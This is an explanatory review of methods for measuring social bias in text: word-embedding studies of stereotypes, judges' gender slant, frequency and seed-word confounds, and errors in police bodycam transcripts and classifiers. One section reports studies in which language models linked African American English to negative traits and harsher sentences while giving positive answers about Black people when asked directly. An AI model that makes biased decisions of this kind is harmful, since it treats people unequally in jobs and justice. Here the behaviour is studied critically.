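The adjectives associated with Asian Americans, compared with White Americans, changed most between the 1950s and 1960s and between the 1970s and 1980s. Garg and colleagues link the first change to the 1965 law that opened the country to more Asian immigrants, and the second to continued immigration and the growing number of Asian Americans born in the United States. Words for outsiders, such as "barbaric", "cruel" and "devious", which were on a separate list, became steadily less associated with Asian surnames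 over the century, except around the Second World War. This decline is the strongest part of the finding because it is an average over a list of words that the researchers chose around one theme.

The claim that a new stereotype of quiet, agreeable Asian Americans replaced the old one is weaker. The researchers point to "sensitive", "passive", "complacent", "active" and "hearty" among the ten closest adjectives for 1990. The other five are "inhibited", "dissolute", "haughty", "forceful" and "fixed". Because the list includes both "passive" and "active", it could support several interpretations.

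### Two hundred years of books

Charlesworth, Caliskan and Banaji (2022), in *Historical representations of social groups across 200 years of word embeddings*, searched more than 600 traits and 14,000 words for those closest to each of 14 groups, without choosing themes in advance. The groups included men and women, rich and poor, old and young, and several ethnic groups. They used word vectors for each decade from 1800 to 1999, based on about 850 billion words of English-language books. For each group, they ranked the traits by how much closer each was to that group than to a comparison group, for example closer to Black people than to White people.

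On average, only 34% of a group's ten highest-ranked traits were still in its top ten a decade later. But for nine of the 14 groups, the top traits showed no significant trend toward becoming more positive or negative, according to present-day ratings. "Lonely" and "rebellious" were among the top traits for Black people in 1800, and "untidy" and "unruly" in 1950. The researchers conclude that the content of stereotypes changes while their tone mostly persists.

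In the Princeton surveys, by contrast, the share of students who chose "lazy" as typical of Black Americans fell from 75% in 1933 to 11% between 2000 and 2007. Charlesworth and colleagues suggest that people hide their negative views in surveys, and that books reveal them more indirectly. Both results could also be accurate, because the two methods measure different things. The survey percentages show how widespread a stereotype is. A top-ten list always has ten entries, however small the difference between the two groups becomes, so the list could stay just as negative while the associations behind it weakened.

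Some of the turnover is probably noise. Across all the traits, a group's associations in one decade correlate at 0.82 with those in the next, which is hard to reconcile with two-thirds of the stereotype being replaced every ten years. The associations of men and women also correlate at 0.82, since most traits are about equally close to both. The rankings depend on the small differences that remain, so slight errors can move a trait into or out of the top ten.

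These results also differ from those of the earlier study, which raises a further doubt. The ten traits that Charlesworth's team found closest to Asian people in 1990 are "egotistical", "gullible", "suave", "inconsiderate", "fussy", "listless", "glum", "indecisive", "spiteful" and "evasive". None is in Garg's ten for that decade, although both studies used vectors from the same research group. Charlesworth's team also found that the traits closest to Asian people became less positive over the two centuries, while Garg's team found that words for outsiders became less closely associated with them. The studies used different trait lists, and one represented Asian people by surnames while the other used group labels. Seven of the ten traits in Charlesworth's list also appear in its 1990 list for Native Americans. Charlesworth's team suggests that writers may have disparaged different minorities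 in similar ways, but the overlap could also come from the way embeddings place uncommon words.

The evidence is stronger for the broad pattern than for particular lists. The researchers got similar results from a smaller collection with balanced genres. Kellogg Insight's *How have social stereotypes changed over the last century* describes a later project covering 115 years of books, newspapers and web pages, where Charlesworth again reports surface change with "hidden messages that continue to persist". *Mechanisms upholding the persistence of stigma across 100 years of historical text* starts from a list of 93 stigmatized identities. Its researchers had to merge some of them, such as people with current and past symptoms of bipolar disorder, because each vector stands for a single word.

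### Judges' writing and their rulings

All these studies describe text by many writers. In *Gender Attitudes in the Judiciary*, Ash, Chen and Ornaghi (2024) instead trained separate word vectors on the opinions of individual judges in the US circuit courts (the federal appeals courts below the Supreme Court) and tested whether the vectors predict how each judge behaves.

Their score, gender slant, compares two directions. One leads from words for women to words for men, and the other from family words such as "wife" and "parents" to career words such as "business" and "employment". The slant is the cosine of the angle between them. In the toy space, he − she = (1, −1) and engineer − nurse = (0.2, −0.2), so the two directions are the same and the cosine is 1. Real vectors have 300 dimensions, so a judge's two directions can differ in many other ways. A positive slant links men with careers,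 a negative slant links women with careers, and a slant of 0 means no association between gender and career. Almost all the judges had a positive slant.

Embeddings need a lot of text, so the researchers kept only the 139 judges who had written at least 1.5 million words, out of about 1,000 who served between 1890 and 2013. For each judge, they trained vectors on 25 random resamples of the judge's sentences and took the median slant. They then checked whether the gender direction separated common male first names from female ones, and it did so reliably only for judges with this much text.

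The median judge wrote only 38 sentences that contain both a female word and a family word, too few to measure slant by counting words directly, which would have been simpler. Reading all 380,000 opinions would have cost about $5.7 million, because a law student who compared some of them for empathy towards women needed about half an hour per case, at $30 an hour. The student picked the opinions of high-slant judges as the more empathetic less often, even though every case in the sample had ended in favor of women's rights.

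Circuit courts assign judges to cases roughly at random within each circuit and year, so judges with high and low slant hear similar cases. The table shows what changes when a judge's slant is one standard deviation higher. The average rates are approximate and come from the effects that Ash and colleagues report.

| Decision | Change | Average rate |
|---|---|---|
| Voting against expanding women's rights in gender-related cases | +4.1 points | about 60% |
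| Reversing a female district judge, relative to a male one | +1.0 point | about 20% |
| Choosing a woman to write the court's opinion | −1.7 points | just under 40% |

High-slant judges also cited fewer opinions by women, though this result is less robust. The effects are modest, but unlike the census comparisons, they connect a pattern in someone's writing to what that person did.

Random assignment makes the cases comparable, but high-slant judges may differ from others in ways that affect rulings, most obviously by being more conservative in general. The researchers controlled for judges' characteristics, including their gender and the party of the president who appointed them. High-slant judges also voted more conservatively in divisive cases unrelated to gender, but the difference was smaller than in gender-related cases. Slant made little or no difference to how judges treated colleagues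 who belonged to ethnic minorities or were appointed by Democratic presidents. Slant therefore seems to reflect something specific to gender, along with some general conservatism.

The results do not hold consistently when Ash and colleagues include judges with less text. They attribute this to noisier vectors, which is plausible given the test with first names, but the findings therefore rest on 139 prolific judges. They also acknowledge that they have no outside measure of a "correct" slant. They can rank judges against one another and show that the ranking predicts decisions, but a judge in the middle could still associate men with careers more strongly than the facts of the cases justify.

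## Tests of whether embedding measures can be trusted

Slant scores for judges were reliable only when the judges had written a great deal, so embedding scores depend on more than the attitudes in a text. Researchers have tested what else affects the scores by changing something that should make little difference, such as which of two reasonable word lists represents women, and measuring how much the scores change.

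### The choice of seed words

In *Bad Seeds*, Antoniak and Mimno (2021) collected 178 sets of seed words from 18 highly cited papers, seven of which had reused sets from earlier work on bias. Some sets partly build in the association they are meant to measure. One list for domestic work includes "mom" and "mum", so it will make women look domestic in almost any text. A list for unpleasantness includes "cancer", "poverty" and "jail", which may come up more often in writing about one group for reasons other than dislike.

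To see how much the choice of word list matters, they imagined a scholar asking whether book reviewers portray women more negatively in one genre than in another. They trained vectors on reviews of romance novels and on reviews of history and biography, then used six published sets of words for women to measure how close words for women were to unpleasant words. The six sets gave similar results for romance but very different ones for history and biography. The difference between the genres ranged from very small to large depending on the set, so the scholar's conclusion would depend on which one they used. One set consists of jobs such as "baker", "counselor" and "nanny", which may explain part of the spread.

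How researchers pair the words matters too. The gender direction that Bolukbasi and colleagues used comes from pairs such as "he" and "she". Subtracting one from the other cancels what the two words share, such as being pronouns, and leaves mostly gender. When Antoniak and Mimno shuffled the words into different pairs, the single strong direction disappeared. But when they did the same with pairs meant to capture social class, such as "richest" and "poorest", the shuffled pairs produced a direction that accounted for more of the variation than the original one. A strong direction therefore may not represent the intended concept. Even the properly paired gender direction reflected details specific to the texts. In New York Times articles from the spring of 2016, the words at its male end included "baseball", "pitching" and "syndergaard", the name of a New York pitcher.

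No formula gives the right list of seed words. Antoniak and Mimno recommend documenting where each list came from and repeating the analysis with other lists. Their advice is relevant to the work of Garg's and Charlesworth's teams, who used different seed words and found conflicting adjectives for Asian people.

### Which documents are in the collection

In an earlier paper, *Evaluating the Stability of Embedding-based Word Similarities* (2018), Antoniak and Mimno tested how much word similarities depend on which documents are in a collection. They used six fairly small collections of the kind social scientists study, including five years of opinions from the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the West Coast. For each collection, they made 50 new versions by drawing documents at random with replacement (bootstrapping), then trained new vectors on each version. Every version had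 as many documents as the original, but some documents appeared more than once and about a third of the originals were missing.

In one version of the Ninth Circuit opinions, the ten words closest to "pregnancy" included "viability", "abortion" and "fetus". In another they were "abdomen", "tenure", "stepfather", "wife", "groin", "throat", "grandmother", "daughter", "panic" and "jaw". The two lists have no words in common, although the collection contains about 20 million words. A reader would conclude from the first list that these judges connect pregnancy with abortion law, but might think of domestic violence after reading the second.

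The likely cause is that some words, such as a defendant's name in a court case, are rare overall but very frequent in a few documents. Leaving out one long opinion can remove most of a word's uses. The problem is worse for small collections and long documents, so it affects studies of a single court or newspaper section more than studies of Google Books.

Antoniak and Mimno got stable results in all their tests when they averaged the similarities over many bootstrapped versions. The spread between versions also gives a margin of error. Ash and colleagues resampled their judges' text too, but they drew sentences rather than whole opinions. An unusual case then loses only some of its sentences each time, so the resamples probably understate how much a judge's slant depends on a few cases.

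### How often a word occurs

How common a word is affects its vector, whatever the word means. In *The Undesirable Dependence on Frequency of Gender Bias Metrics*, Valentini, Fernandez Slezak and colleagues (2023) trained vectors on the 1.7 billion words of English Wikipedia with two popular programs, skip-gram and GloVe, and computed a gender score for each of about 222,000 words. Common words leaned towards men with both programs, and rare words also leaned towards women with GloVe.

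This could be because common words really do appear more often in Wikipedia passages about men. To test this, the researchers randomly shuffled all the words of Wikipedia, five separate times. Each word still occurs as often as before, but its neighbors are random, so the shuffled text contains no stereotypes. The scores still leaned towards men for common words, and the effect was large for words that occur more than about 10,000 times.

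The researchers suggest that the cause is the unequal frequency of the seed words. Wikipedia contains "he" 11.8 million times and "she" 3.5 million times, and word vectors encode frequency as well as meaning. A common word can therefore be nearer to "he" simply because both are common.

If the lean is the same for all words of similar frequency, it shifts the zero point but has little effect on comparisons between equally common occupations. Comparisons over time are more likely to be distorted. If "she" became more common relative to "he" in books after the 1950s, that change could account for some of the shift of occupations towards women that Garg and colleagues found, even without a change in how books described jobs. The correlation with the census within each decade doesn't rule this out.

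### A correlation that one control removes

van Loon, Giorgi and colleagues (2022), in *Negative Associations in Word Embeddings Predict anti-Black Bias Across Regions*, show the same fault producing a plausible but false finding. They used 1.12 billion tweets from 214 American metropolitan areas. For each area they took vectors trained on a national sample, continued the training on 500,000 local tweets, and ran the association test of Caliskan and colleagues on the result, with the same names and pleasant and unpleasant words. A higher score means that Black names are closer to unpleasant words.

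They then compared the scores with five measures of racial attitudes or conditions in each area. The table gives the standardized coefficients, which are ordinary correlations when there are no controls. Asterisks mark coefficients significant at the 5% level.

| Measure in each area | No controls | Controlling for Black share of population | Standard controls | Controlling for frequency of Black names |
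|---|---|---|---|---|
| Implicit bias | 0.23* | 0.12* | 0.22* | 0.06 |
| Self-reported bias | 0.23* | 0.16* | 0.14* | 0.10 |
| Racial resentment | −0.19* | −0.09 | −0.10* | −0.05 |
| Opposition to affirmative action | −0.23* | −0.12 | −0.18* | −0.08 |
| Residential segregation | −0.19* | −0.12 | −0.12* | −0.12 |

The implicit bias result in the top row is weaker evidence that the test works than it first appears. The coefficient hardly changes after controls for poverty, education, population, density, rural households and region. But controlling for the share of names in the tweets that are distinctively Black reduces it from 0.23 to 0.06, which is not significant.

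The explanation is that people use positive words more often than negative ones, and embeddings tend to put rare words near other rare words. Where few Black people live, tweets seldom contain Black names, so these names end up closer to the unpleasant words. The score is therefore mostly an indirect measure of how few Black people live in an area. This also explains the three negative rows, which would otherwise mean that people in places with more racial resentment write more kindly about Black people.

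The researchers say that name frequency explains all these correlations, but the evidence is weaker for segregation. Its coefficient is −0.12 both with the standard controls and with name frequency, so only its significance changed, and with 214 areas a coefficient of that size is borderline significant anyway.

The lesson probably also applies to the original test of European American and African American names by Caliskan and colleagues. van Loon and colleagues cite later work, co-written by Caliskan, in which bias against names typical of minorities was highly correlated with the names' rarity. Some of the effect in the original test may therefore reflect rarity. Researchers could choose names from the two groups that occur equally often in the text, or control for frequency, as in the last column of the table.

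### Scores that come out too high

Ethayarajh, Duvenaud and Hirst (2019), in *Understanding Undesirable Word Embedding Associations*, explain mathematically why frequency gets into the association test. The cosine divides by the lengths of the two vectors, and the length of a vector depends on how common the word is. Suppose a neutral word has a vector of length 4, and its product with "pleasant" and its product with "unpleasant" are both 6. If the vector for "pleasant" has length 5 and the one for "unpleasant" has length 4, then

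cos(word, pleasant) = 6 / (4 × 5) = 0.300

cos(word, unpleasant) = 6 / (4 × 4) = 0.375

The neutral word now appears to lean towards "unpleasant". The test is fair to neutral words only if the two attribute words are equally common, a condition that Caliskan and colleagues did not state. Ethayarajh and colleagues thought the problem was minor for gender, because pairs such as "man" and "woman" are about equally common in most collections. The counts of "he" and "she" in Wikipedia suggest that they were too optimistic.

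They also show that the test is easy to rig with short lists. "Door" is more male than "curtain" if the attribute words are "masculine" and "feminine", but more female if they are "man" and "woman". In both cases the effect size is 2, the maximum, and the reported p-value is 0. This demonstration is less damaging than it looks, because one word on each side allows only two arrangements, and the p-value is 0 only because the calculation leaves out the original one. Including it would give 0.5. Caliskan and colleagues also used much longer lists. The test's dependence on word frequency is a more serious fault, because longer lists don't remove it.

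Their replacement measure leaves out the division by word length. For a pair such as x = "man" and y = "woman", the score of a word w is

w · (x − y) / ‖x − y‖

This score is the position of the word's vector along the gender direction, without rescaling the vector's length. For skip-gram vectors, the researchers could also calculate what the score would be if the vectors reproduced the counts of neighboring words exactly. They compared the actual and calculated scores to see how much the training program itself adds. The table gives the average size of the gender association, ignoring its direction, for words in Wikipedia.

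| Type of word | Number of words | Expected from the text | Found in the vectors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gendered by definition ("queen", "dad") | 164 | 0.231 | 0.522 |
| Stereotyped ("nurse", "architect") | 68 | 0.253 | 0.450 |
| Other words, chosen at random | 200 | 0.125 | 0.119 |

The vectors made stereotyped words almost twice as gendered as the direct counts imply. "Nurse" scored −0.190 in the counts and −1.047 in the vectors, where negative means female. The calculation depends on estimated constants, but the vectors and counts match closely for ordinary words, which suggests the estimates are reasonable.

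It is less clear whether the difference is an exaggeration. A vector also reflects indirect associations. If "nurse" often occurs near "caring", and "caring" often occurs near "she", the vector for "nurse" moves towards "she" even if the passages about nurses mention no women. Those indirect links are also in the text, but a reader who treats an embedding score as a count of how often writers describe nurses as women will overestimate how often they do so.

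### Analogies that cannot return the obvious answer

The best-known evidence of bias in embeddings is the analogy "man is to computer programmer as woman is to homemaker", from the title of a paper by Bolukbasi and colleagues. To solve such an analogy, a program subtracts the vector for "man" from the one for "computer programmer", adds the vector for "woman", and finds the nearest word. Nissim, van Noord and van der Goot (2019) point out in *Fair is Better than Sensational* that the standard programs never return a word from the question, so they cannot complete "man is to doctor as woman is to" with "doctor".

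The three researchers removed this restriction and reran the famous examples on the Google News vectors. The usual formula returned "doctor" for "doctor" and "computer programmer" for "computer programmer".

Without the restriction, the method also fails on ordinary analogies, so this result doesn't show that the vectors are free of bias. Accuracy on a standard set fell from 74% to 21%, often because the method completed "man is to king as woman is to" with "king". Subtracting "man" and adding "woman" moves a vector only a short way, so the nearest word is usually the one it started from. The analogy task therefore reveals little about bias, with or without the restriction.

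Researchers also choose which answers to print. Nissim and colleagues traced the examples through successive versions of a 2019 paper by Manzini and colleagues. In the first version, Manzini's team had accidentally entered its queries the wrong way round and still found answers that looked racist. One example in a later version completes "Christian is to familial as Muslim is to" with "warzone". Nissim and colleagues found that "warzone" ranked about 7,000th on average among the answers to that query.

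### Stereotypes that survive their removal

Bolukbasi and colleagues proposed removing gender bias by setting the gender component of words such as "nurse" to zero. Gonen and Goldberg (2019), in *Lipstick on a Pig*, tested whether this removes the stereotype or only keeps the usual measure from detecting it. They took the 500 words that leaned most towards men before the correction and the 500 that leaned most towards women, and used a program given no gender labels to sort the corrected vectors into two clusters. The clusters matched the original leanings for 92.5% of the words, compared with 99.9% before the correction. For a different method, which limits bias during training, the figure was 85.6%.

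After the correction, "nurse" is no longer closer to "she" than to "he", but is still close to "receptionist", "caregiver" and "teacher". A program that screens job applications could learn to prefer the vocabulary of male-dominated jobs without using gender directly.

The 1,000 words were the most male and most female in the vocabulary, so they were the easiest to sort. The most male words included "rookie" and "journeyman", and the most female ones "bra" and "breastfeeding", so the clusters also partly separate sport from clothing and motherhood. No reasonable correction would put "rookie" next to "breastfeeding". Ethayarajh and colleagues say the correction works as intended, but only for the word pairs that define the gender direction. They attribute some of its poor results to how Bolukbasi's team chose the words to leave unchanged. With a different rule for choosing them, the same correction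 kept 94.9% of appropriate, strongly gendered analogies, such as king and queen, compared with 16.5% under the original rule.

Because of this finding, researchers can't treat a score of zero on the gender direction as proof that a text is unbiased. Two newspapers could have the same score even if one of them confines women to a narrow set of subjects.

### From vectors to the behavior of software

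Much of the concern about biased vectors rested on the assumption that programs built on them would be equally biased. Goldfarb-Tarrant, Marchant and colleagues (2020) tested this with hundreds of models in *Intrinsic Bias Metrics Do Not Correlate with Application Bias*. They made vectors more or less stereotyped by removing selected sentences from the training text or by moving words' vectors closer together or farther apart after training. They measured the bias in each set of vectors with the association test, then built the set into a program and measured how differently the program treated the groups.

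In one task, a program had to decide whom a pronoun refers to. In "The nurse treated the farmer because she was screaming", a program that relies on stereotypes will wrongly connect "she" with the nurse. Scores on the association test correlated moderately with the program's errors when the vectors came from skip-gram, but not when they came from fastText, which also uses parts of words. For hate speech detection in English and Spanish, the researchers found no consistent relationship and sometimes a negative one. They concluded that developers should not use the association test to judge whether they have reduced bias, but the researchers still consider it a good way to describe human texts.

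*Analyzing Correlations Between Intrinsic and Extrinsic Bias Metrics of Static Word Embeddings* (2024) replies that the original comparison used different words for the test and the task. When it took the test words from the task itself, it found moderate to high correlations for pronouns but still little or none for hate speech. Even vectors that scored zero on the test produced a gap of about 0.1 in F1 (an accuracy measure from 0 to 1) between sentences that fit the stereotype and sentences that contradict it. *Choose Your Lenses* (2022) found a similar pattern in language models, where a bias score correlated strongly with the models' behavior when both came from the same data but hardly at all (r² = 0.025) when the score came from other data.

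An association score can help predict behavior on a task that uses the same words, but it is a poor predictor of anything less closely related. The same caution applies to Caliskan's comparison of name scores with employers' replies to résumés.

### Counting neighbors instead of comparing vectors

One repair is to do without vectors. Valentini, Rosati and colleagues (2021), in *On the interpretation and significance of bias metrics in texts*, count how often a word occurs within ten words of a female word or a male word, and take

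score = ln [ P(word near female words) / P(word near male words) ]

In Wikipedia the score for "nurse" is 1.316. Since e^1.316 is about 3.7, "nurse" is 3.7 times as likely to turn up near a female word as near a male one, a statement that no cosine can give. The score also has a simple 95% confidence interval:

score ± 1.96 × √(1/f + 1/m)

Here f and m count how many times the word occurs near female and male words. Suppose "nurse" occurs 300 times near female words and 200 times near male ones (invented counts). The interval for the ratio is then 3.1 to 4.5, and with a tenth of the text it widens to 2.1 to 6.6.

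This measure matched the census about as well as the embeddings did. Its correlation with the share of women in each occupation was 0.69, compared with 0.71 for both kinds of vectors. On the shuffled Wikipedia, it leaned only slightly towards men, and the lean did not depend on word frequency.

However, the measure's interval treats every occurrence as separate evidence, so one long article about a nurse can count as much as a hundred short ones. This makes the interval too narrow, which bootstrapping whole documents would correct. The measure also works only when the words appear together. Ash and colleagues used embeddings because this was too rare in most judges' opinions.

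Rodriguez, Spirling and Stewart (2023), in *Embedding Regression*, offer a way to keep the vectors and still get error margins from little text. They start with vectors that someone has already trained on a large collection. For each single use of a word such as "immigration", they average the vectors of the surrounding words and adjust the result so that very common words don't dominate. Every use now has its own vector, and a regression can relate these vectors to facts about the speaker:

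vector for this use = b₀ + b₁ × Republican + b₂ × (another characteristic) + …

Each b is a vector, and the length of b₁ measures how differently the two parties use the word when the other characteristics are equal. A length can't be negative, so chance alone makes it larger than zero, much as it inflated the early estimates of partisanship in Congress. Rodriguez and colleagues handle this by shuffling the speakers' labels and checking how often a difference at least as large appears. The problem of seed words remains, since someone still has to choose words to interpret the direction of b₁.

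### Tests of association in language models

Recent language models have no single list of word vectors to examine, because they represent a word differently in every sentence. Anyone can also ask them questions directly. Researchers first adapted the old test by putting the seed words into short sentences. Later they compared how likely a model is to produce a stereotyped sentence and a less stereotyped one. According to the review of this work in *Status Association Does Not Reliably Predict Decision Leakage* (2026), the tests can disagree, and a model's score can change while its behavior stays the same.

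Asking a language model directly doesn't show whether it is prejudiced, because developers train models not to express prejudice. In *AI generates covertly racist decisions about people based on their dialect*, Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues (2024) therefore tested models without mentioning race. They adapted the matched guise technique from linguistics, in which listeners judge the same speaker in two dialects. The models received texts in African American English or standard American English and had to choose adjectives or jobs for the writer, or decide a hypothetical court case. They linked the African American English texts to more negative traits and less prestigious jobs, and more often chose conviction and the death penalty. When the question named Black people, the same models gave much more positive adjectives. Training on human feedback had reduced the prejudice models expressed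 about Black people when asked directly, but not their prejudice against the dialect.

Bai, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Explicitly unbiased large language models still form biased associations*, returned to the psychologists' original format, giving eight models a list of words and asking them to write one of two names, such as "Ben" or "Julia", after each. The models reproduced stereotypes about race, gender, religion and health, although they did well on explicit tests of prejudice. In a second test the models chose between people, for example deciding which of two candidates should get a supervisor's job and which a clerical one. The word-list scores predicted these choices better than scores based on the models' embeddings did.

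A model might complete the word list in a stereotyped way because published psychology experiments are full of such answers, so the link between its associations and its choices is the more important result. However, *Status Association Does Not Reliably Predict Decision Leakage* reports no reliable link for associations with social status. The two results may be compatible if association scores predict decisions only when both concern the same groups and the same stereotype, as with the older vectors.

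The models in the 2024 and 2025 studies are now out of date, so the sizes of their biases are weak evidence about current models. The studies are still useful for choosing a test. Comparing a model's decisions on matched cases reveals more about whether it treats two groups differently than measuring its associations does.

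## Errors in ratings, transcripts and classifiers

Studies of police stops and political speeches start from labels given by people, so their scores depend on who gave the labels and how well a program reproduces them. In police studies, the scores also depend on the transcript. Errors that affect one group more than another can make a difference appear where none exists, or hide a real one.

### Raters with different histories

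*The Subjectivity of Respect in Police Traffic Stops* (Golazizian, Rahmati and colleagues, 2026) analyzes the respect ratings that 27 annotators gave to a subset of the stops in the Los Angeles project. One to four annotators rated each video. Five of the 27 had worked in law enforcement, two had been arrested or incarcerated, and 20 had neither background.

The team used a regression with a separate baseline for each annotator to test which facts about annotators predict their ratings. Only the annotator's own history with the justice system was a significant predictor, with a coefficient of 0.541 for ratings of officers on the scale from 1 to 5. Race, age and gender did not predict the ratings.

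Surprisingly, the two annotators with a history of arrest or incarceration rated officers 0.553 points higher than the unaffiliated residents did (interval 0.206 to 0.900). The former officers rated officers 0.526 points higher than the residents did (0.141 to 0.911), and they also rated drivers 0.837 points higher. For comparison, the racial gap in the Oakland students' respect ratings was 0.23.

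A coefficient estimated from two people is weak evidence about everyone with an arrest record. Its interval could be as narrow as it is only if annotators with the same background typically differ by no more than about a quarter of a point, and two people are too few to check that for their group. The null results for race, age and gender are also weak evidence of no difference, because only large differences would be detectable with 27 annotators.

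The ratings may also reflect things other than respect. Annotators scored officers 1.36 points lower when they thought the officer had a foreign accent. Either those few officers behaved very differently from the rest, or annotators tend to hear an accent as disrespect.

### One correct rating, or an average

Many studies treat each rating as an imprecise measurement of a true value and assume that averaging more ratings gets closer to it. But if people with different histories judge the same conduct differently, a larger panel only gets closer to the average view of the kinds of people the researchers recruited. Carelessness does not fully explain the disagreement. Given only the annotators' written reasons, with any mention of the rating removed, language models predicted the rating correctly about 60% of the time and were usually one point off otherwise.

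The Los Angeles team therefore trained a language model to predict how a particular annotator would rate a stop, given the transcript and the annotator's background. Its predictions of the ratings of officers were off by an average of 0.35 points for the two annotators with a history of arrest or incarceration, 0.57 for the unaffiliated residents and 0.74 for the former officers. Further training reduced the last figure to 0.70. The error may be lowest for the first group because the model learned the habits of only two people, whose ratings also varied less than the former officers' did.

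An averaged rating is still reasonable for comparing groups of drivers. A rater who gives every officer an extra half point doesn't change the gap between Black and white drivers, provided the same mix of raters judges both groups. But suppose former officers rated 40% of the stops of white drivers and 10% of those of Black drivers. With the coefficient of 0.526, officers who stopped white drivers would score 0.3 × 0.526 = 0.16 points higher only because of who rated them. Assigning videos to raters at random prevents this.

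Averaging is harder to defend if raters disagree about the gap, for example if one group thinks officers are curter with Black drivers and another sees no difference. The coefficients above don't show whether that happens, since they measure how generous raters are overall. In Oakland, according to Jurafsky's slides, the raters' own race made no difference to the gap, which supports averaging there. When judging a single officer in a single stop, differences in generosity don't cancel out, so the choice of raters could decide the result.

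### Errors in the transcript

The Oakland study relied on professional transcribers. Anyone who wants to analyze a whole department's recordings needs software, and the usual measure of its accuracy is

word error rate = (wrong words + missing words + added words) / words actually spoken

Field, Verma and colleagues (2023), in *Developing Speech Processing Pipelines for Police Accountability*, trained the speech recognition program Whisper on hand-transcribed vehicle stops and tested it on 20 stops by officers who were not in the training data. The error rate was 12% to 13% for officers and 44% to 49% for drivers and other members of the public. Civilians stand further from the microphone and say little, and even human transcribers often marked their speech as unintelligible. Srbinovska, Srbinovska and colleagues (2025), in *Towards AI-Driven Policing*, reported the same difficulty with footage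 from Rochester, New York.

Some transcription errors are hard to spot because the wrong words make sense. Before the extra training, Whisper transcribed a partly inaudible remark that something had "expired" in December as "The fire started in December." A person checking the transcript would have to replay the audio to notice. *Automatic transcription in policing contexts* therefore sorts wrong words by whether they make sense in context and whether they change the meaning, instead of only counting them.

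There is little evidence on whether transcription accuracy differs by dialect for this kind of audio. Field and colleagues note that earlier research on speech recognition found racial differences, but they found no significant one. Their trained model's error rate was 43.55% for Black civilians and 49.07% for white civilians. These figures are based on only 120 and 130 utterances, so one noisy recording could change either of them a great deal. They also compare speakers by race, and not all Black speakers use African American English. A study of officers' respect needs a different test, of whether the software transcribes officers equally well when they talk to Black and white drivers. For example, it may transcribe an officer more accurately when he says "sir" to one driver than when he says "my man" to another.

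### Who said it

Software must also identify who is speaking, a task called diarization. When Field and colleagues marked out the officers' speech for their program, it made errors in 12.8% of words. When the program had to find the officers' speech itself, the rate rose to 31.5%, and the number of words it wrongly added rose from about 3 to 12 per 100. It often labeled the speech of other people near the camera as the officer's.

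Vishnoi, Khurana and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Operational Conversational Intelligence*, report a diarization error rate of 44.71% for a system designed for body-camera audio. The rate is the sum of three errors, measured as shares of total speaking time: speech that the system missed (23.00%), noise or silence that it mistook for speech (13.99%) and speech that it attributed to the wrong speaker (7.71%). Most of the error therefore came from detecting speech rather than from telling speakers apart. The final transcript attributes 9.73% of its words to the wrong speaker.

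These figures are rough. The test used eight recordings totaling 31.5 minutes, and only four came from body cameras. The others included a television interview and two debates in the British Parliament. The system's word error rate of 32.44% is based on 484 words, or about three minutes of speech.

A larger study, Piza and Reid's *AI vs. human transcription* (2026), had similar results. It compared automatic and human-edited transcripts of 176 videos, about 23 hours of footage from a large US police department. The software captured much of the wording but was noticeably worse at identifying who said it, especially when several people were talking. They consider automatic transcripts suitable for searching footage, but unsuitable where it matters who said what. Northeastern Global News' *AI turns bodycam footage into text. Can it keep the speakers straight?* (2026) describes an extreme case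 from Heber City, Utah. Software picked up dialogue from *The Princess and the Frog*, which was playing at the scene, and the police report drafted from the recording stated that the officer had turned into a frog.

Mistakes about speakers would distort a respect score in a direction that is hard to predict. If the software credits a driver's "yes, sir" to the officer, the officer gains a formal title. If it credits a driver's "come on, bro", the officer gains an informal one. Suppose that one in ten of the utterances credited to officers are really the driver's, and that officers' own words score 0 on average with everyone. If the drivers' words would score −0.3 for Black drivers and +0.2 for white drivers (invented figures), then

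measured score, Black drivers = 0.9 × 0 + 0.1 × (−0.3) = −0.03

measured score, white drivers = 0.9 × 0 + 0.1 × 0.2 = +0.02

The false gap of 0.05 is as large as the coefficient in the Oakland study. If Black drivers are instead more deferential, perhaps because they are more worried about how the stop will end, the same mistake would hide a real gap. The Oakland result is fairly safe from this problem because people labeled who was speaking, but a replication using automatic transcripts would not be.

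### How unequal errors create a gap

In the next example, only the classifier makes errors. Officers speak to two groups, A and B, and 10% of the utterances each group hears are disrespectful. The classifier catches 80% of the disrespectful utterances to each group, but it wrongly flags 5% of the respectful utterances to group A and 10% of those to group B.

| Per 1,000 utterances | Group A | Group B |
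|---|---|---|
| Disrespectful | 100 | 100 |
| Disrespectful and flagged | 80 | 80 |
| Respectful but flagged | 45 | 90 |
| Total flagged | 125 | 170 |

The classifier labels 12.5% of utterances to group A and 17% of those to group B as disrespectful, so group B seems to hear 36% more disrespect. Its overall accuracy is 93.5% for group A and 89% for group B, which many researchers would consider good. Collecting more utterances doesn't remove the false gap. With 10,000 utterances per group, the 4.5-point gap is about nine times its standard error, so it would be statistically significant.

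In general, if p is the true share, s the share of disrespectful utterances that the classifier catches, and f the share of respectful ones that it wrongly flags, then

measured share = p × s + (1 − p) × f

False alarms matter most when disrespect is rare. If 100 of every 1,000 utterances are disrespectful, a five-point difference in f applies to the other 900 and changes the measured share by 4.5 points, while a five-point difference in s applies only to the 100 and changes it by half a point. Different false alarm rates can also hide a real gap between groups. If group B's true share were 16% and the two groups' false alarm rates were swapped, the measured share would be 17% for both.

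A classifier of police speech might wrongly flag speech that contains words officers use more with Black drivers, so its false alarm rate could easily differ by the driver's race. Similarly, Google's Perspective wrongly flags comments as toxic more often when they mention the writer's race.

### Correcting the estimate with a random sample

The correction that Kostikova and colleagues applied to German speeches, from *Using Imperfect Surrogates for Downstream Inference*, is called design-based supervised learning. The classifier labels everything, people label a random sample, and the researcher uses the sample to estimate and remove the classifier's error. Chew and Williams (2026), in *Design-Based Supervised Learning with Noisy Human Labels*, give the formula for the corrected value of each text, which is essentially

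corrected value = g + (R / π) × (y − g)

Here y is the human label, g is the program's prediction of y, R is 1 if the text is in the sample and 0 otherwise, and π is the probability of drawing that text.

Suppose the classifier labels 10,000 utterances per group and people check a random tenth of them, so π = 0.1. Let g be the classifier's label, 1 for disrespectful and 0 for respectful. An utterance outside the sample keeps its label. If a person finds that a flagged utterance in the sample was respectful, its value becomes 1 + 10 × (0 − 1) = −9. In the group's total, this cancels out nine unchecked false alarms, each with a value of 1.

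In group B, the sample of 1,000 should contain about 90 false alarms and 20 missed cases, so the classifier flagged 70 too many per 1,000 and the correction lowers 17% to 10%. In group A, there are 45 false alarms and 20 missed cases, so the correction lowers 12.5% to 10%. Neither correction requires knowing the error rates beforehand.

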